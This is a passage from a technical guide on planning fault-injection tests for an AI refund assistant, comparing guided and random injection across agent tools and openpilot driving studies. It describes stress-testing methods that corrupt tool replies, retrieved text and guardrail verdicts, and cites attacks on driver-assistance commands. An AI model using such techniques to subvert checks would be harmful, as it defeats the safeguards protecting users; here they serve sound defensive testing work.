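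The detection rating also becomes a prediction that an injection can check. *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021) ties the rating to the chance that a control catches the cause of a failure. The team gave the lost confirmation a 7 because it had some doubts about the refund tool's duplicate check. If the check rejects the second payment in every run, the 7 was too pessimistic.

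For this to work, the detection rating has to describe controls in the running product. Car designers often use it to rate test methods instead. Under AIAG's (2020) corrections to the handbook, a design's detection rating reflects how well proven a test method is and whether its results arrive in time to change the product. By that definition, the injection campaign would itself be one of the controls, so the team would be planning the campaign based on its own confidence in it. The monitoring scale in a supplement to SAE International's standard is closer to what a tester of the refund assistant needs.

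Multiplying by detection has a weakness of its own: it lowers the scores of severe faults whose controls the team trusts. If everyone were sure of the duplicate check, they would give the lost confirmation a 1 for detection. Its score would then be 8, the same as the timeout's, even though nobody had ever tried the check. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) asks whether the risk of a hazard is really less severe because somebody can detect it. For a tester, the answer should be no until the control has stopped the fault at least once. A reasonable precaution is to reserve a few runs for every control that stands between a fault and a hazard rated 8 or more.

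The Action Priority table includes a similar precaution, perhaps by accident, because it gives some very severe failures High or Medium priority even when detection is almost certain. Panyukov and colleagues find it inconsistent to alert managers to a failure the design has already ruled out, but a tester could use the alert as a reminder to check that the design has done so.

### When occurrence comes back

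The team can still use occurrence ratings to break ties. The outdated policy has a 5 and the lost confirmation a 3, so the team might as well start with the policy. The team can also use occurrence to rule out faults that can't happen, such as a duplicate message on a connection that prevents duplicates.

It matters most once the results are in and the team has to decide what to repair. The chance that a conversation ends in a hazard through a particular fault is

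P(fault) × P(hazard given the fault)

The injection runs estimate how often a fault causes harm once it occurs, but not how often it occurs. Suppose the outdated policy reaches the planner in one conversation in 200 and leads to a wrong refund in 30% of test runs. That would produce 1.5 wrong refunds per 1,000 conversations. Suppose a lost confirmation leads to a double payment in 60% of runs but happens in only one conversation in 5,000. That would produce 0.12 double payments per 1,000 conversations. The outdated policy would therefore cause over twelve times as many bad payments, even though the lost confirmation looked worse in the tests.

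A team with a small budget can reasonably skip rare faults if it has good records. A new product has no records, and a silent failure leaves little trace even in an old one, so a low occurrence rating may only mean that nobody noticed the fault. With the permissive checker, for example, a bad prompt edit could go unrecorded for months because the checker would raise no alarm.

### Triage of failures that monitors have found

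Boston and colleagues propose rating the failures that monitors report from a running system by severity, probability and exposure. Exposure covers how much of the system the failure affects and for how long. They don't include a rating for detection, which makes sense because a monitor has already caught the failure.

Severity has four levels, adapted from an American military safety standard. People handle failures at the top two levels, third-level failures are sampled periodically, and fourth-level failures are handled by software or deferred. The auditing trial used severity alone, because probability and exposure could not be estimated from one test system.

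The small share of findings that reached human investigators, 243 of 10,453, is less impressive than it sounds. The simulator counted hidden macOS files as documents, so it expected 20 documents where there were 10, and one monitor produced 220 of the 243 findings as a result. Only the other 23 came from the system itself. The team had also set each monitor's severity level in advance, and the software simply gave each finding the level of the monitor that produced it.

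The rule also sent 10,057 findings from one important defect to automatic tracking. The system was reading every type of document as an invoice, and this was one of the defects that hid the planted errors. A refund team that borrows the method should group findings by cause and rate the cause, since thousands of minor findings can come from one serious defect.

### A planner that rescores after every test

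The scores described so far stay fixed while the team works down the list. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner, ADA-ST, that recalculates its scores after each test. It chooses which faults to inject in data centres that train AI models. These data centres have four layers: hardware, firmware that monitors the hardware, management software that diagnoses faults, and orchestration software that takes machines out of service for repair.

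The planner works on a graph in which each arrow is a path by which a fault can spread from one component to another. It gives every candidate test a score:

Score = 0.4 × history + 0.3 × blast radius + 0.3 × coverage gap

History is how often the fault has occurred, and blast radius is the share of all components it could reach. The coverage gap is larger for tests that use paths no earlier test has used. The planner picks the candidate with the highest score, records which paths the test covered, and rescores the rest. If a fault spreads somewhere unexpected in a physical test, the planner adds the new path to the graph and creates more tests around it.

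Kulkarni and colleagues tried this on three generations of hardware. The existing test plans had 233, 459 and 384 tests, but covered only 20% to 25% of the paths because each test stayed within one layer. In simulation, ADA-ST covered every path with 10, 12 and 9 tests, although each test was longer and needed more equipment.

Full coverage was close to guaranteed with enough runs, because every path had at least one test on the candidate list and the score always favors tests that use new paths. On the two newer platforms, random selection from the same list took a median of 14 and 11 tests to cover every path, compared with 12 and 9 for the planner. Changing the weights made a difference of at most one test. Most of the gain came simply from including cross-layer tests on the list, as noted in the paper.

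The team then ran four of the tests on real hardware, and in each the fault spread along the predicted path. In one, a faulty board made some sensors disappear. The health checker examined only sensors that gave readings, so it raised no alarm. In another, the tester made a controller falsely report a dangerous temperature, and the monitoring software accepted the reading. These are good examples of detection that was supposed to work but didn't, though four tests are too few to show how often the graph is right.

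The refund assistant's team can borrow the coverage gap. If two tests have similar scores, the team should prefer the one that exercises arrows in the control structure that no run has used yet. The history term is harder to copy. Kulkarni and colleagues had 72,550 repair tickets from four years of operating one platform, and even those don't cover failures that have never happened.

### Merging the STPA and FMEA lists

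The ranking should cover both STPA and FMEA. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, report that FMEA tends to overlook risks at interfaces and in interactions between components, where STPA is strong. But STPA produces no ratings. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that scenarios can't support decisions about trade-offs without estimates, and that estimates alone give an incomplete picture.

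To merge the lists, the team can write every entry as an injection and compare the injection point, fault type and hazard. Entries that match on all three are one test. The lost refund confirmation is on both lists, so the team keeps the trigger from STPA and the control and ratings from FMEA. Entries that differ only in the hazard can share one set of runs, because the oracle can check all four hazards at the end of every run.

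Entries that came only from STPA need ratings. The team bases severity on the hazard and rates detection by asking which feedback would reveal the problem. If the control structure has no such feedback, the detection rating should be 9 or 10. The merged list might begin like this, again with invented ratings.

| Entry | Source | *S* | *D* | *S* × *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker approves everything | FMEA | 9 | 9 | 81 |
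| Refund amount changes after the checker's verdict | STPA | 7 | 9 | 63 |
| Planner splits a $300 refund into two | STPA | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Outdated policy text | Both | 7 | 8 | 56 |
| Refund confirmation lost | Both | 8 | 7 | 56 |
| Order lookup times out | FMEA | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The split refund comes third even though no component is broken.

### Choosing pairs of faults

The results of single-fault tests can settle which pairs of faults to test in most cases. If the outdated policy alone leads to wrong refunds, the team has something to fix and learns little by adding a second fault. If the checker stops the bad draft every time, the next test combines the outdated policy with a second fault that turns the checker's reject into a pass.

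Some of these pairs have predictable outcomes. For a refund under $200, no one reviews the case after the checker, so a bad draft combined with a flipped verdict will almost certainly produce a wrong payment, and a few runs will confirm it. Testing the same pair on a $300 refund is more informative because the approver might still notice the error.

The tester can find other pairs in the context table for the refund call. In contexts where the planner has to make two mistakes, they can corrupt two messages together, such as the policy text and the order record.

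Faults with a common cause also belong in the same test. In one of their four physical tests, Kulkarni and colleagues injected a coolant leak and an overheating processor at the same time. Both warnings arrived correctly, but the software treated them as unrelated and recommended two separate repairs, a problem that neither warning alone would have exposed. For the refund assistant, an overloaded database might delay the order lookup and the memory read in the same conversation, so those two delays make a more realistic pair than two faults picked at random.

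Another option is lineage-driven fault injection, which Kulkarni and colleagues mention as earlier work. It traces the data behind an output to find the smallest combinations of faults that could change it.

### How many repeats

If a fault leads to a hazard with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that *n* clean runs still allow at 95% confidence:

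*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs without a hazard | Hazard rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives almost the same answer. Twenty clean runs are weak evidence of safety, since the fault might still cause a hazard one time in seven. A test of twenty runs is better for finding frequent problems than for ruling out rare ones.

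A run counts only if it activates the fault. If 12 of the 20 runs activate it, the limit rises from 14% to 22%. The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use. Repeating one customer's message 300 times provides little evidence about other messages, so the tester should vary the wording, the orders and the amounts.

Some kinds of defect take more runs to find than others. In the trial by Boston and colleagues, some monitors fired in every run, while two others fired in 41% of runs between them. One run is enough to find a defect that triggers a monitor every time, but five runs have about a 7% chance of missing an effect that appears in 41% of runs.

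The team could therefore work in two rounds. With a budget of 1,000 runs, it could first give the top 20 entries 20 runs each, or 400 in total. It could then use 280 more on the most severe entry that has not yet produced a hazard, bringing that entry to 300, and the last 320 on 16 pairs. Once an entry produces a hazard, the team can stop repeating it and start on the repair, unless it wants to estimate how often the hazard occurs. Those estimates are rough, since six hazards in 20 runs are compatible with a rate from about 12% to 54%.

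The number of repeats should also depend on occurrence. If a fault arises in one conversation in 1,000, a limit of 14% means at most about 14 hazards in 100,000 conversations, and the team may decide not to test it further. If the planner makes a certain mistake in one conversation in 15, the same limit allows more than 900 hazards, so that entry should get many more repeats.

Runs also differ in how much effort they take. Kulkarni and colleagues count effort in units, from 1 for a short test of one component to 8 for a two-hour test with two technicians and all four layers. In the refund assistant, runs that involve the human approver take the most effort. At five minutes each, 300 of these runs would take 25 hours of someone's time. The team could use a scripted approver for most of them and a real one where human judgement is the control under test.

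After a repair, a new prompt or a model update that could affect the result, the count for that entry starts again from zero.

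## Turning an entry in the analysis into a test that can be run

A ranked entry becomes a test once software can inject the fault into the running product and record what happens. Most tools do this with an interceptor, a piece of code between two components that can delay, drop or change what passes between them. The team already has an injection point, a trigger and an oracle from the analysis, but still has to find or write an interceptor for that point.

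### What four existing tools inject

Iannillo's *ChaosLLM* describes an interceptor that wraps every tool call an agent makes. It can refuse the call, delay the reply, never reply, return obvious garbage or return a slightly wrong answer. Iannillo tested it in 225 runs, using three OpenAI models on five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill. Delays did no harm in any of 45 runs. Slightly wrong answers caused the most silent failures. According to the results table, 24 of 45 runs ended in a wrong answer with no sign of trouble, though the text gives 26. Obvious garbage also led to a silent wrong answer in seven of 45 runs, although Iannillo writes that agents cope well with it.

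*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) also wraps tool calls. Faults are injected at random, with both the type of fault and whether one occurs chosen on each call. Some of the tasks resemble the refund assistant's, with tools for checking orders, processing returns and searching a knowledge base. Gupta ran 1,280 episodes on two models that are now old, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and used 320 of them to compare fault types, with 80 episodes for each condition. Of these 80, 79 succeeded with only timeouts, 78 with partial replies, 77 with a mixture of faults and 75 with rate limits, where a service refuses calls that come too fast. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but that rests on a difference of only a few episodes. Stale data, the fault closest to an outdated policy, occurs only in the mixture, where it affects about 2.6% of tool calls by the benchmark's settings, so Gupta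 did not measure its effect separately.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) combines fault injection with tracing, which records every message, tool call and model call in a run. The tool can inject faults wherever it records, and a rule can limit them to one agent, one phase of the work or one channel. So far, the researchers have measured only the effects of one-second delays. In a demonstration with two agents, delaying one model call made the run about 1.05 seconds longer, and delaying one message made it about 1.3 seconds longer. In ChatDev, a larger system whose agents write software together, the same delays added 48 and 59 seconds on average. The medians were 14 and 7 seconds, so a few very slow runs must have raised the averages. ChatDev's runs can also vary without any fault, so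 some of the extra time may be ordinary variation.

In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) inject faults in the most places. They inject ten types of fault into five multi-agent applications, at tool calls, model calls, messages between agents and guardrail checks (which allow or block a request). Each injection is defined by its place, the condition that activates it and the operator (the change to make). They wanted to find out whether a language model can work out from the logs what went wrong.

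### Which entries the tools can reach

| Place | What the four tools offer | Refund entry within reach | Refund entry that needs more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | Delay, drop, cut short, misdirect | The draft's reasons stop halfway | The draft gives a false reason |
| Model calls | Delay, error, malformed reply, overlong context | The planner's model is unavailable | The planner issues a specific bad refund call |
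| Tool calls and replies | Refuse, delay, repeat, garble, alter the reply | The order lookup times out | The refund amount changes after the checker's verdict |
| Guardrail checks | Override the verdict | The checker approves everything | The checker misreads the policy in the same way as the planner |
| Retrieved text | Altered replies, if the agent calls the retriever as a tool | Outdated policy text, once the tester supplies the old page | The same fault, if the product pastes passages straight into the prompt |
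| Memory | No ready-made fault | None | The notes belong to another customer |

The order-lookup failure, which the team ranked last, is the only entry on the merged list that all four tools can produce without extra work. A team that used only a tool's standard faults would therefore spend most of its budget on its lowest-ranked problem.

Much of the extra work is small. ChaosLLM lets the tester supply a function that changes a reply, and Seyedghorban and colleagues designed their tool so that users can add new faults and new places to inject them. To change the refund amount after the verdict, a tester needs an interceptor that edits the call before it reaches the refund tool. To inject a fault into memory, the tester can wrap the function that reads the notes.

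To reproduce the lost refund confirmation, the interceptor has to let the refund tool pay and then discard the reply. Making the tool unreachable in ChaosLLM won't work because it stops the call before the tool runs, and neither will a timeout in ReliabilityBench, which returns an error without running the tool. In both cases the refund never happens, so the planner is right to try again.

Some entries are beyond any interceptor. A weakness that the planner and checker share through their training, for example, lies inside the models.

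### EAST's formal mapping

In the table, entries are matched to tools by hand. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) formalise this step for robot arms in a simulator. They collected 107 reports of hazards and failures from 15 papers and kept 81 that described a safety consequence or a condition a tester could check. They grouped these into seven classes, such as unsafe contact and failure to keep hold of an object. A mapping Γ(*c*) lists which of eight operators may represent each class *c*. For example, one operator moves an object and another delays an arm's commands. Two experts checked the classes and the mapping.

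An operator ω can test class *c* on a pair *u*, made up of a task and the model that controls the robot, only under four conditions:

Eligible(*u*, *c*, ω) ⟺ *Q*(*u*) ∧ App(*u*, ω) ∧ ω ∈ Γ(*c*) ∧ Ctx(*u*, *c*, ω)

Here is how the conditions would apply if the refund team wanted to test H1 (a refund the policy does not allow) by replacing policy text:

- *Q*: the task runs without a fault. The assistant can handle an ordinary refund request.
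- App: the operator has something to act on. The tester can intercept the retrieved text.
- Γ: the operator is on the list for this class. The team has accepted outdated text as a possible cause of H1.
- Ctx: the situation contains what the test needs. The order is between 31 and 60 days old, so the two versions of the policy disagree.

EAST then picks concrete settings and rejects those that make no sense, such as moving an object to a position from which the simulation can't start. It sets the list of tests and their order before any test runs. The main experiment had 74 eligible combinations of task, control model and operator. EAST generated tests for all of them in each of five repetitions and got valid evidence for 63.

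Mapping by hand is slower, and two people may make different choices, but it produces more specific tests. An operator called "replace policy text" doesn't specify that the order should be 45 days old, so somebody has to add that to its settings. The formal version lets software list every eligible combination that no test has covered.

The mapping from safety classes to operators seems to have contributed little. Tian and colleagues switched off EAST's components one at a time and compared the results on the same 480 candidate tests. The full method produced valid tests from 81.0% of them. Removing the check on settings lowered this to 60.6%, but removing the guidance from the safety classes raised it slightly, to 82.1%, and barely changed the rate of safety violations. There were eight operators, each permitted for at least two classes, so the mapping excluded few choices. In the main experiment,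 35.3% of EAST's valid tests violated a safety requirement, compared with 36.1% of tests chosen at random from the legal ones, though EAST's tests covered more combinations.

These results come from simulated robots, so they are only indirect evidence about software agents. They still suggest that the refund team could reasonably map its top 20 entries by hand, using EAST's eligibility conditions as a checklist.

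### Checks on a test's validity

A team can learn nothing about an entry from a run that finishes without a hazard, most often because the fault was never activated. When Iannillo made a tool hang, 15 of 45 runs still produced the right answer, but the agent never called the blocked tool in any of those 15. Every run that did call it failed, so the success rate was zero among runs that activated the fault, compared with one third across all runs.

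EAST distinguishes faults the tester requested from faults that took effect, then checks whether the robot encountered the dangerous condition. In a first round of 1,600 injections, every fault took effect, but the robot encountered the dangerous condition in only 76.9% of runs. For example, a changed setting for a handover between two arms can't matter if the run ends before the handover. For the refund assistant, the log should include the original and altered messages and show that the planner received the altered one and then made a decision.

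The same task also has to succeed without the fault. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) inject faults into agents that serve customers of a simulated shop and airline, but only after the agent has solved the task without the fault. For a fault that changed an item in a shop order, they prepared 30 cases, and each of the five agents solved only 18 to 22 of them without the fault. Without this check, failures on the remaining cases could have been mistaken for effects of the fault.

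A single clean run may succeed by luck, so the refund team should do several. It should also do a few runs with the interceptor passing everything through unchanged, to check that the interceptor itself isn't causing problems. Tian and colleagues did 1,600 runs of this kind, and none produced a false report of a safety violation.

It is harder to check whether a fault resembles one that occurs in practice. ChaosLLM makes text slightly wrong by randomly editing single characters, which might turn "30 days" into "30 dqys". A forgotten policy page, by contrast, is well written, consistent and wrong in one number. ChaosLLM's faults also last for the whole run, although Iannillo points out that most incidents in production are temporary. Gupta names a plausible source for each fault, such as an inconsistent cache for stale data, but this is weaker evidence than an incident record. The best material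 for the refund team is the shop's policy page from last year, as it actually appeared, and the shop's old incident reports that show how such pages reached customers.

Lastly, the oracle has to detect silent failures. Gupta's oracle checks the final state of the simulated service instead of the agent's answer, for example whether a flight reservation exists in the right passenger's name. An agent that reports a booking it never made will therefore fail the check.

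However, checking only the final state can miss a violation that happened earlier. In 82 of EAST's 515 valid runs in the main experiment, the robot completed its task despite a safety violation. In one, a swapped instruction led the robot to release an object in the wrong place, and the task still counted as complete. Similarly, the refund assistant could show a customer somebody else's order and then pay the right refund. The payment record would be correct, so the oracle for H4 (a conversation that contains another customer's details) has to search the whole conversation.

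Language models often misidentify the fault when they judge a run from its log. Zhang and colleagues tested five models on 275 logs, 25 of them without a fault. The best model's first guess at the fault type was right for 24.8% of the faulty runs, and no model got both the type and the location right in more than 22%. When the fault turned a guardrail's verdict into a pass, each model listed that fault among its top three guesses in at most one of 25 cases. The permissive checker is the refund team's top entry, so the test's oracle should compare payments with the policy and ignore the checker's verdict.

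### When an agent relies on a false input despite contrary evidence

If a valid run ends with a wrong refund, the fault affected the outcome, but the planner didn't necessarily fail to use evidence against the fault, because the planner may never have received any. The planner needs better instructions if it received the current policy and failed to apply it, but better information if it received only the old one.

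He et al. specify when the stronger claim holds. The contrary evidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the false information, concern the same thing in the same state, and be unaffected by the injection. Together with what the agent already has, it must be enough to contradict the false information. The step at which the evidence is complete, *T*<sub>E</sub>, must also come before the step at which the agent first uses the fact in question, *T*<sub>S</sub>.

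They tested five agent configurations in 1,191 faulted runs, using only cases where the agent could have found the truth in time through ordinary tool calls. In one fault, the airline's tool reported a successful change to a booking but left the booking as it was, like a refund tool that accepts a call but never issues the refund. The agent could discover the problem by reading the booking again.

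In the main analysis of this fault, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs.

| When contrary evidence appeared | Runs that relied on the false report |
|---|---|
| Before the agent first used the report | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

All 101 runs show that agents tend to believe a tool that reports success, but only 17 show an agent relying on the report after receiving evidence against it. DeepSeek-V4-pro believed the false report in all 30 of its runs but never read the booking again, so those runs don't show how it treats contrary evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna read the booking again in time in all 29 of its runs and believed the false report once.

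When the interface included a cue to read the booking back, four of the configurations relied on the false report in 76 of 115 runs, compared with all 115 without the cue. A refund team could add a similar cue after each refund call and test whether the planner then checks the payment.

Agents can still use a false value when the evidence against it is in view. Another injected fault moved the date of a return flight earlier, and the outbound flight in the same tool reply contradicted the new date. Agents used the false date in all 149 runs.

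He and colleagues also distinguish correcting a belief from repairing the damage. In 26 of the 27 runs where evidence arrived late, the agent had stopped endorsing the false report by the end. That is a good sign, but admitting a mistake after making a payment does not reverse the payment.

Working out these timings takes human effort. In a human-labelled sample, the best automated method found the exact step at which the agent first relied on the false information in only 45 of 88 runs. It recognised 93% of the cases where contrary evidence had appeared in time, but only 9% of those where none had appeared.

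### A complete test for "outdated policy text retrieved"

This test combines the fault from the FMEA row with an ineligible order from the context table. The refund window is 30 days, down from 60 last year.

| Part of the test | Value |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H1: the assistant has paid a refund that the policy does not allow |
| Setup | A test copy of the shop contains a $60 pair of shoes, bought 45 days ago and never refunded. The customer asks for the money back. |
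| Injection point | Retrieved policy text, between the retriever and the planner |
| Fault | Last year's refund passage replaces the current one, with its original wording and date |
| Trigger | The retriever returns the current refund passage while the planner is handling this order |
| Duration | Every retrieval in the conversation |
| Activation check | The planner's input contains the 60-day limit and not the 30-day limit, and the planner goes on to decide |
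| Clean runs | Five without the interceptor and five with it passing the text through unchanged. The assistant must refuse the refund in all ten. |
| Oracle | The payment record shows a refund for the shoes |
| Also logged | The planner's draft and reasons, the checker's verdict and every refund call |
| Repeats | 20 activated runs, with the customer's wording varied |

The price keeps the human approver out of the test. The interceptor takes a few lines of Python:

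```python
def retrieve_with_fault(query):
    original = retrieve(query)
    delivered = [OLD_PASSAGE if p.id == "refund-window" else p
                 for p in original]
    log(original=original, delivered=delivered,
        changed=(delivered != original))
    return delivered
```

The tester replaces the product's retrieval function with this one. The replacement works whether the planner calls the retriever as a tool or the product pastes the text into the prompt. The test order supplies the right context, so the code doesn't need to check the order's age. If the planner never looks up the refund window, `changed` stays false and the run doesn't count.

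To check that the fault is realistic, the team can put the old page back into a test copy of the document store and ask ordinary refund questions. If the retriever never returns the old page, customers may never encounter the injected fault. If it often returns the old page together with the current one, the team needs a second version of the test, in which the planner receives both passages with their dates. The current passage then meets all of He and colleagues' conditions for contrary evidence, provided the dates make clear which rule applies.

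EAST sorts every run into one of six outcomes, and the refund team can use the same ones.

| Outcome | What it looks like in this test |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure error | The model supplier's service goes down |
| Invalid test | The log can't confirm which passage the planner received |
| No trigger | The old passage arrives, but the customer leaves before the planner decides |
| Ordinary failure | The assistant answers the wrong question and pays nothing |
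| Defended | The planner or the checker refuses the refund |
| Safety failure | The shop pays for the shoes |

When a result is "defended", the team should also record which component blocked the refund. If the planner drafted a refund and the checker stopped it, the planner did follow the old policy. If the planner refused, the tester should read the reasons it gave. It may have found the 30-day limit elsewhere, perhaps in memory left from an earlier conversation, which the test copy should have cleared.

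Comparing the two versions helps the team choose a repair. If the shop pays only when the old passage arrives alone, the planner can apply the current rule when that rule is retrieved, so the team should remove old pages from the document store and give the checker its own copy of the limit. If the shop also pays when both passages arrive, the planner is using the wrong one, and the team could have the retriever discard expired passages before they reach the planner.

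## Whether guided injection causes more hazards than random injection

The outdated-policy test needed a hazard analysis, a prepared order and an activation check. Random injection needs much less preparation, so the extra work is worthwhile only if guided injection causes more hazards, or different ones.

Three studies, in 2018, 2022 and 2026, have directly compared guided and random injection. All three used openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from Comma.ai that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. The research teams overlapped, so the studies aren't fully independent. In each comparison, researchers used STPA to choose the trigger, which is when to inject the fault. The studies therefore test whether STPA is good for choosing triggers, but not whether STPA or FMEA is good for choosing injection points or fault types.

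### The number of possible faults in driving software

The version of openpilot in the 2018 study had 146 Python files and over 22,000 lines of code. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) listed 98,400 faults for driving systems from NVIDIA and Baidu, and estimated that simulating them all would take 615 days. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites over 53 billion ways to flip two bits in the neural network of a production system. At one minute per simulation, trying them all would take about 100,000 years.

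How quickly random injection finds a hazard depends on the share of faults on the list that cause hazards, not on the length of the list. If that share is *h*, finding the first hazard takes about 1/*h* runs on average. That is three or four runs at 29% and 200 runs at 0.5%. Both percentages appear in the openpilot studies.

### STPA contexts as triggers in 2018

In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh corrupted the data openpilot received from the radar, the camera and the car's speed and steering sensors. They simulated five scenarios in which one car followed another, and injected 17 types of fault, including rain on the camera image and a ghost vehicle on the radar.

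The guided faults took effect in unsafe contexts from an STPA context table. In one context, the car is less than two or three seconds behind the car ahead and closing in, so an acceleration command would be hazardous. The random faults had the same types and targets but took effect at random times.

| | Guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Planned runs | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Activated faults | 3,678 | 5,640 |
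| Runs with a hazard | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazards per activated fault | 35.8% | 29.0% |
| Hazards per planned run | 23.3% | 29.0% |
| Hazards without an alert to the driver | 402 | 877 |

Guided injection caused hazards at a higher rate per activated fault than random injection in all five driving scenarios. Its rate per planned run was lower overall and higher in only one scenario, because in about a third of the guided runs the unsafe context never arose and the fault was not activated. Rubaiyat and his co-authors emphasise the rate per activated fault and conclude that guided injection covers hazards better, though they add that the idea needs larger experiments.

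Which rate a team should use depends on how much time it loses to runs that don't activate the fault. Each run took about four and a half minutes, so the 1,962 guided runs without an activated fault used about six days of simulation. A team that can set up the context beforehand, as the refund team does by preparing an order, avoids most of these runs and can reasonably use the rate per activated fault.

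Even that rate overstates the benefit of guided injection, because triggers occurred much more often for some fault types than for others. Only 25% of the guided ghost-vehicle faults took effect, compared with 90% of the guided faults in the predicted path, and the predicted-path faults that took effect nearly always caused a hazard. The activated guided faults therefore included a larger share of the dangerous types. Reweighting the random results to the same mix of types raises their hazard rate from 29.0% to 33.6% and shrinks the gap from about seven percentage points to about two.

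Another difference between the campaigns probably favoured random injection. A guided fault ended when the unsafe context ended, while a random fault continued until the end of the run. Possibly because of this difference, random injection caused hazards more often with several fault types, as these rates per activated fault show.

| Fault type | Guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lane positions in the predicted path | 99.8% | 78.3% |
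| Rain on the camera image | 92.9% | 67.5% |
| Ghost vehicle on the radar | 21.9% | 14.2% |
| Random errors in the radar readings | 35.6% | 54.2% |
| Car ahead invisible to the radar | 8.3% | 32.5% |
| Wrong steering angle | 31.1% | 38.5% |
| Wrong distance from both radar and camera | 27.3% | 32.7% |

A random fault that starts early has a long time to do damage, while a guided fault can end before the car reaches a hazardous state. Testing this explanation would require repeating the experiment with equal fault durations.

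Hazard counts also don't show how many hazards share a cause. Faults in the predicted path caused 539 of the 1,316 guided hazards, probably all because lane keeping depends on a single source for the path. Random injection caused hazards with 16 of the 17 fault types and guided injection with 13. The three extra types were fog, brightness and blur, with one hazard each, so this is weak evidence that random injection finds more kinds of problem. But random injection also caused more than twice as many hazards without an alert, so a team looking for silent failures would have learned more from the random runs.

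These results are old and come from early software. The simulator used a small lane detector that the researchers built because the real vision module wasn't open-source. The hazard rates have little bearing on openpilot today, but any guided campaign can have triggers that never occur.

### Start time and duration in 2022

Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, varied both when a fault started and how long it lasted. They studied deliberate attacks, but their hazard rates also show how timing changes a fault's effect. The faults altered openpilot's acceleration, braking and steering commands in a driving simulator, and a simulated driver could take over. Random start times fell between 5 and 40 seconds into a 50-second run.

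| Start | Duration | Runs | Runs with a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random, 0.5 to 2.5 seconds | 14,400 | 39.8% |
| Random | Fixed at 2.5 seconds | 1,440 | 53.5% |
| From the context | Random, 0.5 to 2.5 seconds | 1,440 | 26.9% |
| From the context | From the context | 1,440 | 76.6% |
| From the context, with faulty values that adapt to the car's state | From the context | 1,440 | 83.4% |

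The first four rows all use fixed faulty values, so the differences between them come from timing. The 26.9% result is odd because, when faults were short, starting them in an unsafe context caused fewer hazards than starting them at random.

Part of the reason is that a fault has to last long enough to cause a hazard. In a sample of acceleration faults, only those that started after about 24 seconds and lasted at least 1.5 seconds did so. But faults with random start times were just as short and still caused hazards more often. One possible explanation is that the trigger fires as soon as the car enters an unsafe context, when some safety margin is left, while a random start sometimes falls later, when the cars are closer together. Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues don't discuss this.

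When the context also determined the duration, the rate rose to 76.6%, well above both campaigns with random starts. This is a rate per planned run, so guided injection was ahead even counting any runs in which the fault never took effect. The scenarios probably helped, because in all of them a car cruising at 60 mph approached a slower one, which made an unsafe context likely.

The same could happen with the refund assistant. A well-timed fault that does no harm may only have been too brief, so the tester should repeat the run with a longer fault before moving the entry down the list.

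### STAFI and the difference between place and moment

The 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues introduces STAFI, a method that flips two bits in the weights of openpilot's neural network. Cosmic radiation or low voltage can flip bits in computer memory, and the usual error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit but not two. The network keeps using the altered weights, so the error persists from one camera frame to the next.

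STAFI chooses the bits by searching inside the network. It first gives every weight *w* the score

*I*(*w*) = (*g* · *w*)²

where *g* is the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight affects the error in the network's predictions. The search keeps the 100 weights with the highest scores. It then flips candidate bits in those weights on recorded driving data and measures how far each flip moves the predicted path in a chosen direction, such as forward or to the left. It keeps the bit with the largest effect and repeats the process for the second bit.

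STAFI uses STPA to choose when to activate the flips, but not in this search. When the car is too close to the one ahead and closing in, STAFI activates the flips that cause acceleration. When the car is moving fast near the left edge of its lane, STAFI activates the flips that steer left.

Zhao and colleagues combined four ways of choosing bits with two ways of choosing when to inject the fault. They ran the full method 400 times, across four driving scenarios and five kinds of fault. The percentages are the shares of runs in which the car got too close to the one ahead or left its lane.

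| How the bits were chosen | Too close, random time | Too close, STPA time | Left lane, random time | Left lane, STPA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all weights | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| At random from the 50 top-ranked weights | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| At random from the 20 top-ranked weights | 3% | 1.5% | 1% | 1% |
| By the full search | 31% | 42.25% | 68% | 76% |

STPA timing didn't help when the bits were poorly chosen. The car left its lane in 1% of runs even without a fault, so most of these bit flips did nothing measurable. For the 20 top-ranked weights, the rate of getting too close fell from 3% to 1.5% with STPA timing, although a difference that small could be due to chance. According to the paper's text, context-based timing increased hazards for every method, but its table contradicts this.

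With searched bits, STPA timing did raise both hazard rates and shorten the average time from fault to hazard from 6.50 to 3.64 seconds. Collisions increased less, from 21.5% to 24.5% of runs for forward collisions and from 59% to 61% for side collisions. With a few hundred runs per rate, those differences could also be due to chance.

The random times came from a window between 20 and 40 seconds, when the car was already moving fast and had closed some of the gap. Injecting faults at random times across the whole minute might have caused fewer hazards, so the comparison may understate what STPA timing adds.

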